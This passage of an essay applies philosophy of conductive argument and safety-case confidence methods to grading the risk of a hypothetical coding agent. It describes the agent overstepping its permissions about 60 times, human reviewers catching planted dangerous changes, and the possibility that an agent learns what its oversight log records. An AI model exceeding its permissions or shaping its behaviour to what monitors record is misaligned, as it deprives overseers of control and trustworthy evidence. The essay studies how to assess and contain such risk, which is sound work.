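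This reply helps when the people judging have seen many cases, but it doesn't address another of Wohlrapp's points, that the range of exceptions depends on how you word the principle. Hitchcock unintentionally gives an example. The con "there is some danger of abuse" is too vague for the test, so Hitchcock specifies that doctors would put a non-negligible number of people to death against their will. The range of exceptions is now narrow and the con is strong, mostly because of the rewording.

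Robert Pinto, another philosopher of argument, raises an objection that Hitchcock finds convincing. To recognise the pension proposal as an exception, you must already have judged that the needs of old people outweigh the saving, so the test depends on the weights it was meant to determine.

Pinto's objection is less damaging when the conclusion is about an outcome. For example, the principle might be that serious damage is unlikely if a person checks each change. An exception would be a case where someone checked the changes and serious damage happened anyway, which we can recognise in an incident record without weighing any considerations. Govier's test may therefore work better for estimating a risk than for the moral questions that inspired it, although with good records it becomes an ordinary estimate of frequency.

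### Pinto's three questions

Pinto does not expect to measure reasons on a numerical scale either. In most cases, Pinto thinks, the best we can hope for is a judgement that one consideration or set of considerations is stronger than another. That is often enough, since we only need to know which side is stronger and roughly by how much. The method breaks the judgement into parts:

- **Importance.** How much does the feature behind the consideration matter? Compare a situation that has this feature with one that has the other, and say whether you prefer it "just a bit", "a fair amount" or "to a great extent".
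- **Degree.** How fully is the feature present? Make the comparison again with both features at their actual levels. This gives the relative weight of the two considerations.
- **Risk.** How risky is it to rely on the consideration: high, medium, low or not at all?

The force of a consideration depends on its weight and on the risk of relying on it. Pinto sketches how to go from single considerations to whole sets. Hitchcock finds the account very abstract and in need of real examples, and Pinto agrees that it is unfinished.

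This comparison needs two changes before it can be used for a safety grade. First, because one feature is good and the other bad, the company should compare having both features with having neither. Second, it should ask which option is safer, not which it prefers. Otherwise, the time the agent saves could influence a judgement about danger.

### The human check against the oversteps

The company can now weigh P3 against C2 using Govier's test and Pinto's questions. It first considers the current check, in which one person spends about 37 seconds on each change.

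In Govier's test, the principle behind P3 is that, other things being equal, serious damage is unlikely if a person checks each change before it takes effect. This fails when the reviewer is rushed or has grown careless from long habit, when the flaw is subtle, or when the agent does the damage while it works rather than through the change it submits. These are all common, so P3 is a fairly weak reason. The principle behind C2 is that, other things being equal, an agent that exceeds its permissions is a real danger. This fails when the permissions were stricter than necessary or nothing valuable was within reach. Those circumstances are also common, but they seem to cover fewer cases, so C2 is somewhat stronger.

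Pinto's questions take longer:

- **Importance.** Imagine a perfect check on an agent that oversteps all the time, and then no check on an agent that never does. The first is probably safer by a fair amount, because a coding agent does most of its damage through the code it submits, and an obedient agent can still submit a terrible bug.
- **Degree.** The actual check is far from perfect. The oversteps are also rare, at about 60 in the six months. With both at their real levels, the check still seems worth having at the price of the oversteps, but only just.
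- **Risk.** Nobody has measured what the reviewer catches, so relying on P3 is highly risky. C2 rests on a log of things that happened, and the risk of relying on it is low. This tips the comparison to C2.

So far the methods agree. Now suppose the company limits each reviewer to 80 changes a day. It also plants 50 dangerous changes, and the reviewers catch 45 of them.

| | Hurried, untested check | Slower, tested check |
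|---|---|---|
| Govier's test | C2 is somewhat stronger | Depends on how the company words the principle |
| Pinto's questions | C2 is just a bit stronger | P3 is stronger by a fair amount |

Under Pinto's questions, the improvement raises the degree of P3 and lowers the risk of relying on it. Under Govier's test, the old principle has as many exceptions as before, because it is about checks in general, not this one. The company can remove some of the exceptions by writing a narrower principle about people who spend six minutes on each change and catch nine in ten planted dangers. But it could keep adding details until the principle described only its own agent, and then there would be no other cases in which to look for exceptions.

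Pinto's method gives the more useful answer here, mainly because it addresses the case at hand, and it also shows the company what to work on. Its answers still depend on weighing considerations, though, and someone who thought a perfect check less important could reverse the first of them. The planted changes are also only a sample, and real dangerous changes may be harder to spot than the ones the company thought of.

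### Changing the question

Both comparisons left out when the overstepping happens. If the agent oversteps by running a command or opening a file, it does so before there is any change to review. P3 may then not address C2 at all, however much weight P3 has.

Weighing pros and cons can miss the point when one side treats a concern as paramount, so that it overrides ordinary reasons. Paglieri (2013) draws this lesson in *Critical Review of Conductive Argument* from the constitutional debates that Kauffeld studied. A list of merits persuaded few opponents in those debates because they treated the danger of abused power as paramount. The supporters had to raise an equally paramount concern before weighing could begin.

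Someone at the company may likewise hold that an agent that ignores its permissions can't be low risk, whatever else is true of it. Telling this person that the human check outweighs the oversteps won't persuade them. It would be more useful to ask what the agent could reach by overstepping, and what would stop it. The staff could count how many of the 12 logged cases a reviewer would have seen in time. If the answer is 11, C2 is a smaller con than it looked. If it is none, the company needs some other protection, such as narrower permissions that the system enforces automatically.

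Wohlrapp goes further than Kauffeld and thinks that arguments from pros and cons are mostly about such changes of perspective. On this view the conclusion is "not the result of a weighing, whatever that may be". Wohlrapp calls a perspective a frame, and says that it restricts which features people take to be part of the issue. In one example, a town is deciding whether to build a road. Some people see the road mainly as traffic relief, and others see it mainly as a gash in the forest. Progress comes from finding a frame that includes both views.

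Paglieri is not convinced that this example involves frames. In the drawing that looks like either a duck or a hare, you can't see both at once. But someone who wants the road can see that it will damage the forest, and just cares more about the traffic. This is a difference in priorities, and describing the road differently won't remove it.

The objection is sound, but the oversteps may be a real case of conflicting frames. An engineer who thinks of them as bad settings will look at the configuration files, while a safety researcher who thinks of them as disobedience will look at what the agent wrote before it acted. Each may never look at the other's evidence, but that is easy to fix in this case because both people can read the files and the agent's writing.

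Changing the question risks removing a con without dealing with it. For example, if the company asked only whether any of the 12 oversteps did harm, the answer would be no, and the con would disappear. A reasonable safeguard is to ask the person who raised the con whether the new question still covers their worry.

### Decided cases

Courts have long had to weigh factors without a formula, and they stay consistent partly by looking at what earlier courts decided. Fischer suggests that everyday weighing works similarly, and draws on Trevor Bench-Capon, who uses computer models to study legal reasoning. In Bench-Capon's account, a past decision shows that the court preferred one factor to another, and a body of decisions reveals an ordering of values. A good theory of the law has to explain these decisions, much as a scientific theory has to explain observations. Later cases can also change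 what an earlier one means.

The philosopher John Horty has made the idea precise. In the basic version of his model, each case has factors that favour one side and factors that favour the other. The court decides for one side and cites some set of the factors on that side as its reason. The decision gives that reason priority over all the opposing factors in the case. Later courts may decide as they like, as long as they don't create a priority that contradicts an existing one.

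Suppose the company has graded two earlier agents. Agent A had a human check, a clean pilot and some harmless oversteps. Agent B had a human check and some harmless oversteps, but no pilot. The company graded A "low" and B "moderate". Whether this is consistent depends on the reason it gave for A:

- **"Low, because of the human check."** This makes the check outweigh the oversteps. Grading B "moderate" because of its oversteps makes the oversteps outweigh the check, which is a contradiction.
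- **"Low, because of the human check and the clean pilot."** This only makes the two pros together outweigh the oversteps. B had just one of them, so a different grade is consistent.

If B had another con, such as access to customer data, the company would also have been free to grade it differently, which lawyers call distinguishing a case.

The model therefore gives a company a reason to record why it chose each grade, not just the grade. But the basic version treats a factor as either present or absent, so 12 oversteps would count the same as 1,200 unless the company listed them as different factors. Consistency can also preserve a mistake, because if A's grade was too generous, a grade that follows it will be too generous as well.

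Unlike a court's decision, which partly settles what the law is, a company's grade doesn't settle how dangerous its agent is. Fischer has mainly evaluative arguments in mind, and precedent seems suited to those. Past grades can help keep the meaning of "low" consistent across reports, but they are poor evidence of how often a new agent will do damage.

### Whether weights need principles

When we rely on precedent, we assume that a factor that counted in one case will count in a similar way in the next. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who defends the holism about reasons mentioned in the previous section, denies that we can assume this. For example, if something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to think it is blue.

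In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Dancy distinguishes facts that are reasons from facts that affect reasons. Your promise to do something is a reason to do it. The fact that nobody forced you to promise enables that reason to count, but is not a second reason. Other facts make a reason stronger or weaker. If someone needs help, for example, being the only person nearby strengthens your reason to help. The jump in capability with Mythos Preview weakened the reason provided by the record of Anthropic's earlier models, but did not eliminate it.

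Dancy argues from holism to particularism, the view that good moral judgement doesn't depend on a supply of general principles. Someone who judges well sees what matters in the case at hand. A list of weights would mislead, because the weights might change in the next case.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that holism does not lead to this conclusion, because a principle can include the conditions under which a fact counts. For example, "A promise is a reason to act, unless someone forced you to make it" is a general principle that is consistent with holism. They also argue that practical wisdom presupposes that we could, with enough work, set out the relevant considerations in principles of manageable size. Brad Hooker objects in *Moral Particularism: Wrong and Bad* (2000) that we trust other people partly because we can predict what they will do, and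 that someone committed to no principles is hard to predict.

Two coding agents might have the same list of pros and cons but different grades, one "low" and the other "moderate". On the particularist view, this need not be a mistake, because the list leaves out most of the facts, and one of those may have changed how much the listed ones count. For example, the second agent might work on payment systems, where an overstep could do far more harm. There must still be some relevant difference between the agents, since even a particularist can accept that two systems alike in every relevant respect deserve the same grade.

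McKeever and Ridge's reply applies once the grader names the difference. A grader who says that oversteps count for more because the agent can reach payment systems has stated a condition, and it would seem arbitrary to ignore that condition when a third agent has the same access. A particularist might answer that the third agent can reach only a test copy with no real money in it. That is a good answer, and it makes the condition more exact. The philosophers disagree about whether this process could ever end in a complete set of principles, but a company only needs graders who name the difference and then accept being held to it. Hooker's point about trust gives customers and regulators a strong reason to ask for that.

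Two judges of Canada's Supreme Court reached opposite conclusions on whether a law against hate speech was constitutional. Derek Allen studied their reasoning and found that they attended closely to the particulars instead of framing general rules and looking for support for them. Hitchcock suggests that in doing so they may simply have made an unstated rule more specific.

This case is also harder than that of the two agents. The judges had the same law and the same facts, so their verdicts differed because they weighed the considerations differently, not because of a hidden difference between cases.

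### When people weigh differently

Christian Kock, a scholar of rhetoric, thinks that such disagreements can last forever without anyone being unreasonable, because people rank the same values differently. Mark Battersby and Sharon Bailin answer that people can give reasons for their rankings and argue about them. Paglieri sides with Kock and thinks that different priorities are the most typical cause of disagreement.

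Yu and Zenker (2019) similarly argue in *A Dialectical View on Conduction* that there is "no objective handle" by which to evaluate a practical argument if one person's ranking is all that stands against another's. They find a partial solution in Wellman, who called an argument valid if, after any amount of criticism, it would persuade everyone who thinks in the normal way. Most parents would rank taking their son to a film above cutting the lawn, so an argument for taking him works without stating that ranking. It would fail if the parents were selling the house that afternoon, or if the son had already seen the film.

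There is a normal way of thinking about lawns and films. It is much less clear that there is one for AI risk, where experienced people differ widely about what matters. The company's disagreements may also be only partly about values. Two people may disagree about the human check only because they have different beliefs about what reviewers catch.

Persuasiveness has another drawback as a test. In *Conductive Argument as a Mode of Strategic Maneuvering*, Xie (2017) describes a pilot study in which 401 students on introductory logic courses compared two arguments, identical except that the second acknowledged two cons in an "even though" clause. About 81% found the second more persuasive. Only about 11% regarded the cons as reasons or premises. Many said the cons made the arguer seem more thorough or less biased.

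The cons made the case more convincing to the students, although real cons should have lowered their confidence in the conclusion unless they had already thought of them. The study used only one pair of arguments and asked how persuasive they were, not how likely the conclusion was. But it suggests that a risk report could gain credibility by admitting weaknesses, even if nobody had weighed them properly. So a reader's feeling that a report is balanced is weak evidence that its grade is right.

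### Possin's critique

Possin thinks that conductive argument is a mistaken category with no clear boundary, and that there are only two kinds of argument, deductive and inductive. For example, suppose you draw 1,000 marbles from a jar, putting each one back, and 900 are red. You predict that the next will be red. This is ordinary induction, but the 100 marbles of other colours count against the prediction, so it is also a conductive argument on Govier's definition. Vilanova Arias takes almost the opposite position, that every good argument is fundamentally conductive, since even logicians choose their rules by weighing reasons.

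Possin's more practical complaint is that the category doesn't help anyone evaluate an argument. Govier says that there is no formula and that readers must use their own good judgement. Possin would replace the list of pros and cons with what students know as a position paper. Its author states the best arguments for a position, the criticisms of those arguments and the replies to the criticisms. The author then does the same for the strongest rival position.

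This is good advice, and a company could follow it by writing the best case for "moderate" next to its case for "low". But someone still has to judge which reasons are stronger, whether we call the argument conductive or inductive. Possin tells us to adopt the position with the strongest reasons and the weakest criticisms, but admits to having no formula for finding it.

### Agreement between raters

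Whether people can do this reliably is partly an empirical question. Hitchcock counts nine judgements that Govier's procedure requires for an argument with three pros and two cons: the strength of each of the five considerations, the strength of each side as a whole, the difference between the sides, and how large a difference is enough. By the same count, the company's original list of four pros and three cons would require 11 judgements, any of which could be wrong. Hitchcock proposes testing the procedure by giving the same arguments to several trained evaluators and measuring how far they agree. He also notes that Govier did not carry out the final steps on her own main example.

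In the same year, Paglieri complained that philosophers were discussing these arguments with almost no systematic evidence. Xie's later experiment provided some evidence about persuasion, but not about whether two people who apply Govier's questions to the same argument will reach the same verdict. Rohlinger and colleagues came closer to what Hitchcock wanted to measure when they found patchy agreement between reviewers of defeaters. Those reviewers were judging how well someone had described a doubt, not how much it weighed, but it would be unwise to assume that they would agree more about weight.

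The company could run a small test by asking ten people to compare P3 with C2, separately and before any discussion. Suppose seven say that C2 is stronger and three say P3. Despite the majority for C2, only 24 of the 45 possible pairs of people agree (21 pairs who chose C2 and three who chose P3). Two people picked at random would therefore agree 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected if everyone had tossed a coin. One comparison is too few to judge the method by, so the company should include several others, some of which ought to be easy.

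Ten colleagues may share the same blind spot, so high agreement would not prove that the weights were right. Disagreement is often more informative, especially if each person has answered Pinto's questions separately. If they disagree about how well the reviewer performs, the company can run more tests with planted dangerous changes. If they disagree about how far to trust the log, the company can audit it. If they agree on all of that but still differ over how much an overstep matters, more testing is unlikely to settle the disagreement, and whoever signs the grade will have to choose a ranking and defend it.

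## Combining considerations by calculation

Colleagues who weigh the same considerations differently may want to use a formula because everyone who enters the same numbers gets the same answer. But someone still has to choose the formula and the numbers. Whether a calculation should replace judgement or only check it depends largely on whether anyone can test those choices against actual outcomes.

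### Scores for pros and cons

The simplest method is to score each consideration for strength, add up each side and compare the totals. In *Wellman And Govier On Weighing Considerations In Conductive Pro And Contra Arguments*, Fischer tries two scales on an argument with four strong pros, five moderate cons and five weak cons:

| Scores for strong, moderate, weak | Pros | Cons | Stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|
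| 3, 2, 1 | 12 | 15 | Cons |
| 10, 5, 2 | 40 | 35 | Pros |

Fischer gives the two results the wrong way round, but the verdict still depends on which scale is used. Fischer sees no rational way to prefer one scale to the other.

That is a little too pessimistic, because choosing a scale means deciding how many weaker reasons equal a strong one, and people can argue about that. A strong reason is worth three weak ones on the first scale and five on the second. If a strong reason counts as 1, a moderate one as *m* and a weak one as *w*, the pros outweigh the cons whenever 5*m* + 5*w* is less than 4. A company that used scores could report this boundary instead of a single total, and readers could check which side their own weights fall on.

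Two other faults are harder to repair. Splitting one con into two raises the total for the cons without adding any information. The grade also depends on how far the pros outscore the cons, but a five-point lead doesn't correspond to any probability or number of incidents.

Calculation is easier to defend when the strengths come from track records. In *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification*, Pollock imagines that Jones, a professional forecaster who is right 90% of the time, predicts rain. Smith, who relies on an aching bunion and is right 80% of the time, predicts no rain. Pollock thinks we might still be weakly justified in expecting rain, but not if Smith were right 89% of the time.

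Likelihood ratios give the same result. If rain was as likely as not beforehand and the two forecasters make their mistakes independently, the odds of rain are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.8) = 2.25 to 1, or 69%. If Smith's accuracy is 89% instead of 80%, the probability drops to 53%. The calculation doesn't need an invented scale, because both forecasters have a record. The company has no such record of how often agents that overstep their permissions go on to do serious damage.

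### Claims that must all be true

Suppose a safety argument needs eight claims to be true, and the company is 95% confident of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all eight are true is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Even if they aren't independent, the chance is at least 60%, because the chance that at least one claim is false is at most 8 × 5%, or 40%.

Confidence falls sharply in a large argument. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) consider a tree in which every claim needs four others and each item at the bottom has 99% confidence. Multiplying the confidences gives 96% one level up, 85% at the second level, just over half at the third, and less than 10% at the fourth, where the top claim depends on 256 items. Adding the doubts instead reduces confidence at the fourth level to zero.

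A more thorough safety case usually contains more claims, so these formulas tend to make it look worse. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that smaller steps can deserve more confidence than one big one. For example, at the most demanding levels of an aviation software standard, developers check the code against detailed requirements, and the detailed requirements against general ones. A less demanding level lets them go straight from the general requirements to the code. But the formulas only reflect the added confidence if someone enters higher numbers for the smaller steps. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either formula for general use.

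Some philosophers doubt that confidence in a claim should follow the rules of probability. Henry Kyburg pointed out that a conclusion drawn from several uncertain premises can be less probable than any of them. Pollock objects to treating justification as a probability because probability theory gives every necessary truth a probability of 1. We would then have been fully justified in believing Fermat's conjecture before Andrew Wiles proved it. This is a real problem for claims that are matters of proof, such as that a program meets its written specification. It has less force for claims about what an agent will do, because logic alone can't settle them.

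### Claims that support the conclusion separately

When separate pieces of evidence each support the same claim, the company should multiply the doubts instead. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and analysing the code without running it gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

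Overlapping doubts have opposite effects in the two kinds of argument:

| | Eight claims at 95%, all needed | Two separate supports, 95% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts overlap as much as possible | 95% | 95% |
| Doubts are independent | 66% | 99.5% |
| Doubts never overlap | 60% | 100% |

Assuming independence is therefore cautious when all the claims are needed and their doubts overlap, but too generous when separate supports share a weakness.

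Bloomfield and Rushby then suppose that the assessors are only 90% sure that the two methods are independent. They multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. This seems wrong. If the methods aren't independent, the assessors still have the result from testing, so their confidence should be about 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or 99%. Such a mistake is easy to miss when each multiplication looks reasonable, but comparing the answer with the confidence from one method alone is a quick way to catch it.

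### Bayesian networks

Most real arguments partly overlap, and a Bayesian network can represent this. It is a diagram of uncertain facts in which arrows show which facts influence which others. The analyst supplies the probability of each fact for every combination of the facts that point to it, and software calculates the other probabilities.

Bloomfield and Rushby build one for software testing, with illustrative numbers that they describe as "plucked from the air":

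- The specification is correct 99% of the time.
- The software is correct 99% of the time if the specification is, and 50% of the time if it isn't.
- The test oracle, which judges the results, is correct 95% of the time if the specification is, and 2% if it isn't.
- Faulty software passes the tests 5% of the time with a correct oracle and 30% with a bad one.

Among 10,000 such projects, the specification would be correct in 9,900, and 99 of those would have faulty software. It would be wrong in the other 100, and 50 of those would have faulty software. Faulty software has a 6.25% chance of passing in the first group (0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30%) and a 29.5% chance in the second (0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 30%). About 6 faulty programs from the first group and 15 from the second would therefore pass, which is 21 out of 149, or 14%.

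An analyst who ignored the link between the oracle and the software would have used the oracle's average quality and arrived at 6.5%. The network's estimate is more than double that because a wrong specification tends to make both the software and the test faulty.

Bloomfield and Rushby report 33.07% for the same quantity. That figure can't follow from the inputs they print, since faulty software passes at most 30% of the time, even with a bad oracle. The discrepancy matters little in an illustration, but a reader could easily take the two decimal places as a sign of care.

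Software can't build the network from a safety case, because the case doesn't record these dependencies. Someone has to think of them, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider that thinking more valuable than the numbers.

### Belief functions

A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is hardly any. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by letting an analyst leave some belief uncommitted. Belief in a claim is the amount committed to it, and its plausibility is the total not committed against it.

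Suppose the company decides that the agent's good behaviour under observation puts 0.6 on "safe enough" and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. The oversteps put 0.3 on "not safe enough" and leave 0.7 uncommitted. Dempster's rule multiplies the parts in pairs:

| | Oversteps: not safe (0.3) | Oversteps: uncommitted (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour: safe (0.6)** | 0.18, contradictory | 0.42, safe |
| **Behaviour: uncommitted (0.4)** | 0.12, not safe | 0.28, uncommitted |

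The rule discards the contradictory 0.18 and rescales the rest to sum to 1, which gives 0.51 for "safe enough", 0.15 against it and 0.34 uncommitted. Belief that the agent is safe enough is therefore 0.51, and the plausibility, which also counts the uncommitted share, is 0.85.

The gap between 0.51 and 0.85 is useful because it shows how much the company doesn't know. But discarding contradictions can be dangerous. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure it is concussion, and each gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. The tumour is the only diagnosis both allow, so the rule treats it as certain. It is also hard to say what observation would show that the company's 0.6 should have been 0.4.

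### Graydon and Holloway's tests

Engineers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a safety argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016), working at NASA, examined twelve of them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five used Bayesian networks, six used belief functions or related theories, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the original papers' examples where they could, altered them, and checked whether the answers were still believable.

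They found implausible results for nine of the twelve techniques. They couldn't test the other three because two of the papers had no worked example they could reproduce, and the example in the third was unsuitable.

In one example, a system has 21 hazards, there is good evidence that the developers have dealt with each of them, and the technique rates the support for the safety claim at 0.801. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence about one hazard with a strongly unfavourable result, the rating fell only to 0.765. They then described 19 of the well-handled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the rating fell to 0.079. With six of the techniques, good evidence could mask missing or contrary evidence, and three were very sensitive to how the analyst divided up the hazards.

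Another technique gave about 90% confidence that a system was safe, given 99.9% confidence that the hazard list was complete. With only 0.1% confidence that the list was complete, it still gave 86%, which is implausible for someone with so little faith in the list.

In another counterexample, two systems have the same set of failure frequencies and the same set of severities, but the most severe failure happens once in a billion demands in one system and once in a thousand in the other. The technique doesn't distinguish them because it records frequency and severity separately. The company would make the same mistake if it graded how often the agent does damage and how bad the damage can be, and then combined the two grades. It should pair each kind of damage with its own frequency.

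Only two of the twelve techniques came with any empirical support. For one, 31 master's students judged example arguments, and the technique's answers differed from theirs by roughly one step on a five-point scale. But the researchers had used the same students' answers to set up the technique. The support for the other was expert opinion. Of 21 safety experts, 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and the rest were neutral.

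Graydon and Holloway also note that nobody has trustworthy figures for how strongly a given kind of evidence supports a given claim. They suggest testing whether different analysts get similar answers for the same argument, whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system give similar answers, and whether systems given higher confidence have fewer accidents. The last test would be the most convincing, but it is hard to run because accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential.

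### Soundness first

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these techniques fail because they use numbers to decide whether an argument is sound. In their method, reviewers first decide whether it is sound by checking the logic and resolving the defeaters, and only then estimate confidence. A hazard with strongly unfavourable evidence, or a hazard list with 0.1% confidence, would stop the process before anyone calculated an average.

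This deals with the extreme cases, but a weaker version of the problem remains. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from a second and 10% from everything else. Confidence that the developers have dealt with these is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively. The confidence in the parent claim is the weighted average, 90.5%.

That average is the chance that the system can cope with a single hazard picked in proportion to its risk. The chance that it can cope with all of them is at most 80%, because that is the confidence in the weakest part. The average might be the right figure for a system that meets one hazard in its life. A coding agent will probably meet many kinds of hazard over 100,000 tasks, so the lower figure is more relevant.

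Bloomfield and Rushby would give numbers a limited role: comparing arguments, finding weak spots and deciding how much effort a less critical system needs. NCC Group (2024), Adelard's parent company, similarly says in a set of slides that the purpose is to explore assessments and trade-offs rather than deliver verdicts.

Both verbal and numerical estimates can mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on numerical estimates that left out much of the uncertainty, even though engineers were seriously worried about the seals in cold weather.

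One formula that Bloomfield and Rushby take from nuclear safety is especially useful for a grade:

overall risk = P(argument right) × risk if right + P(argument wrong) × risk if wrong

Suppose the company expects 0.2 incidents if its argument is right, and is 90% confident that it is right. If the argument is wrong, the company might expect ten incidents. The overall expected number is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.18, most of which comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The ten is a guess, but leaving out the second term would mean assuming that there would be no incidents if the argument were wrong.

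The company can also use a calculation to decide what to investigate. If nobody was checking the changes during the clean pilot, its result is consistent with a rate of about 0.5 to 15 dangerous changes per 100,000 tasks. The reviewers caught 45 of 50 planted changes, so their true miss rate could be anywhere from 3% to 22%. Multiplying the two ranges gives about 0.02 to 3.3 incidents per 100,000 tasks, which is far too wide to settle a grade. But the first range spans a factor of 30 and the second a factor of about 7, so the company would learn more from studying how often the agent proposes dangerous changes than from testing the reviewers again.

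### From confidence to failures

Being 90% confident that a system has no dangerous fault is different from expecting it to work 90% of the time. Bloomfield and Rushby connect the two with this formula:

chance of *n* tasks without serious damage = *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

Here *c* is the confidence that the system has no fault that could cause such damage, and *q* is the chance of damage per task if it has one. The first term doesn't shrink as the number of tasks grows, so strong confidence that there is no fault can support a claim about a very long period.

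The value of *q* is usually unknown, so Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo combine the confidence that there is no fault with a record of clean operation, and use whichever value of *q* gives the worst prediction. If the company were 90% confident that its agent had no such fault, then after 20,000 clean tasks the chance of another 100,000 without serious damage would be at least 94%. The worst case is a fault that causes serious damage about once in 54,000 tasks, because it could stay hidden for the first 20,000 tasks and still appear in the next 100,000. If the company were only 50% confident at the start, the minimum chance would drop to 65%.

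Bloomfield and Rushby use this theory to explain why aviation has been so safe. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, and no amount of testing before the first passenger flight could show that. But a new aircraft type starts with a small fleet. Assurance and test flights justify the first few months of service, and failure-free operation then helps justify a longer period with more aircraft. The company could likewise approve 20,000 tasks first, for which the guarantee would be 97%, and then reassess.

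The initial 90% is the weak point. Aircraft engineers can sometimes argue that a control program has no critical fault. That's much harder to believe of a coding agent, which might write a damaging change on any sufficiently awkward task. The pilot must also resemble the later work, and C1 gives reason to doubt that it does.

### Probabilities in AI safety cases

Barrett and colleagues applied Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier formulas to the safety case fragment mentioned above, about taking a model offline within seven days of a new kind of cyberattack. With hypothetical inputs, multiplying the confidences gave about 20% confidence in the fragment, and adding the doubts gave zero. Reaching 95% for this fragment alone would require about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven uncertain components.

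Bloomfield and Rushby later reworked the example. The developer has to detect the attack (48% confidence), update the safety case (81%) and then remove the model (56%). Each figure is conditional on the previous step succeeding, so multiplying them is correct here and gives about 22%. Even with a better formula, the argument remains weak because its inputs are poor.

Many of those inputs have to come from judgement. For example, no test of the model can measure the chance that executives would shut down a profitable model within a day. For such estimates, Barrett and colleagues propose the simulated panel they also used to judge defeaters. It follows the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. One small language model, GPT-4o-mini, played all 50 experts, in 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. The panel stopped when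 its estimates were close enough together or after five rounds.

The panel forecast 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers became known after the model's training data ended. It was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often things happened. It also tended to give less extreme probabilities, and it was more often wrong when its members disagreed, although that pattern narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

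This is encouraging for forecasting in general, and current models would probably do better. But 50 copies of a model aren't 50 independent experts, and good calibration on public events doesn't show that the panel's forecasts of how executives behave under commercial pressure would be well calibrated too. Barrett and colleagues conclude that credible numbers are very hard to get, though trying to get them improves the safety case.

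Anthropic's August 2026 argument also depends on multiplying estimates, which the company states mainly in words such as "unlikely" and "low". This avoids false precision, but readers cannot check the multiplication.

### Where simple formulas beat experts

Formulas have a far better record in fields where researchers can compare predictions with outcomes. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* reviewed 136 studies that compared human judgement with a mechanical rule. The rule almost always predicted at least as well as the human judges.

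*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than clinical ones. They were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the other studies the formula had no large advantage in accuracy, although it would still have been cheaper and more consistent.

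The formulas don't even need good weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes calls a model "proper" if its weights are chosen to fit the outcomes as well as possible, and "improper" otherwise. He reports that improper models that give every predictor the same weight also beat expert intuition at predicting numerical outcomes. His earlier talk, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported the same for random weights, provided that each had the correct sign.

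In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) retells one of Dawes's examples, a model that subtracts how often a couple argue from how often they have sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued.

Weights matter little, as a small calculation shows. Suppose two uncorrelated predictors are on the same scale, and the first should get twice the weight of the second. A score that weights them equally has a correlation of 0.95 with the ideal score, so the two scores rank most cases in nearly the same order. Expertise is needed to choose the predictors and to know whether each one counts for or against.

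This is consistent with Fischer's example, where changing the scores reversed the verdict, because Dawes was interested in accuracy over many cases, most of which aren't close, and Fischer chose a case near the boundary. A bank that scores thousands of loans can accept some mistakes on the close ones, but a company grading one agent has only one case, and people are most likely to ask for a formula when that case is close.

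### Rare catastrophes

These results may not carry over to the risk of an AI catastrophe. Researchers knew which students had done well and which patients had recovered, so they could show that the formulas worked. Nobody has a set of AI catastrophes to compare a formula's predictions with.

Without outcome data, it can also be unclear whether a predictor counts for or against safety. Fewer logged oversteps might mean that an agent is more obedient or that it has learned what the log records. Dawes's random weights worked only because they had the right signs. His models also ignored interactions between predictors, but a safeguard's value depends on how often the agent does something dangerous.

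But none of this favours intuition, because people who grade AI systems lack that feedback too. The lack of data is as much a reason to distrust a confident judgement as a confident calculation, and comparing the two at least shows where they differ.

The company can still use simple formulas for things that happen often enough to check. For instance, it could give a task one point each for unfamiliar code, access to live systems and a request for new permissions. Twelve oversteps are too few to work out the best weights for three predictors, so equal weights are a sensible choice. The company could then check whether high-scoring tasks produce more oversteps over the next month and, if they do, send such tasks to its most careful reviewers.

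## Choosing the grade

The company's calculations produce figures such as 0.2 or 1.18 expected incidents, but its managers and customers will mostly see a grade such as "low" or "moderate". Which grade 1.18 gets depends on where the scale's boundaries are set, and anyone who sets them after seeing the figure can choose the grade they want.

### Fixing the scale

The company should therefore define its grades before the weighing starts. A grade can stand for a probability, an amount of harm or an action the company must take, and it is best to settle all three. Suppose "serious damage" means an outage of more than an hour, or lost customer data that takes more than a day to restore. The company might then adopt this scale:

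| Grade | Expected incidents in 100,000 tasks | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Under 0.05 | Uses the agent with routine monitoring |
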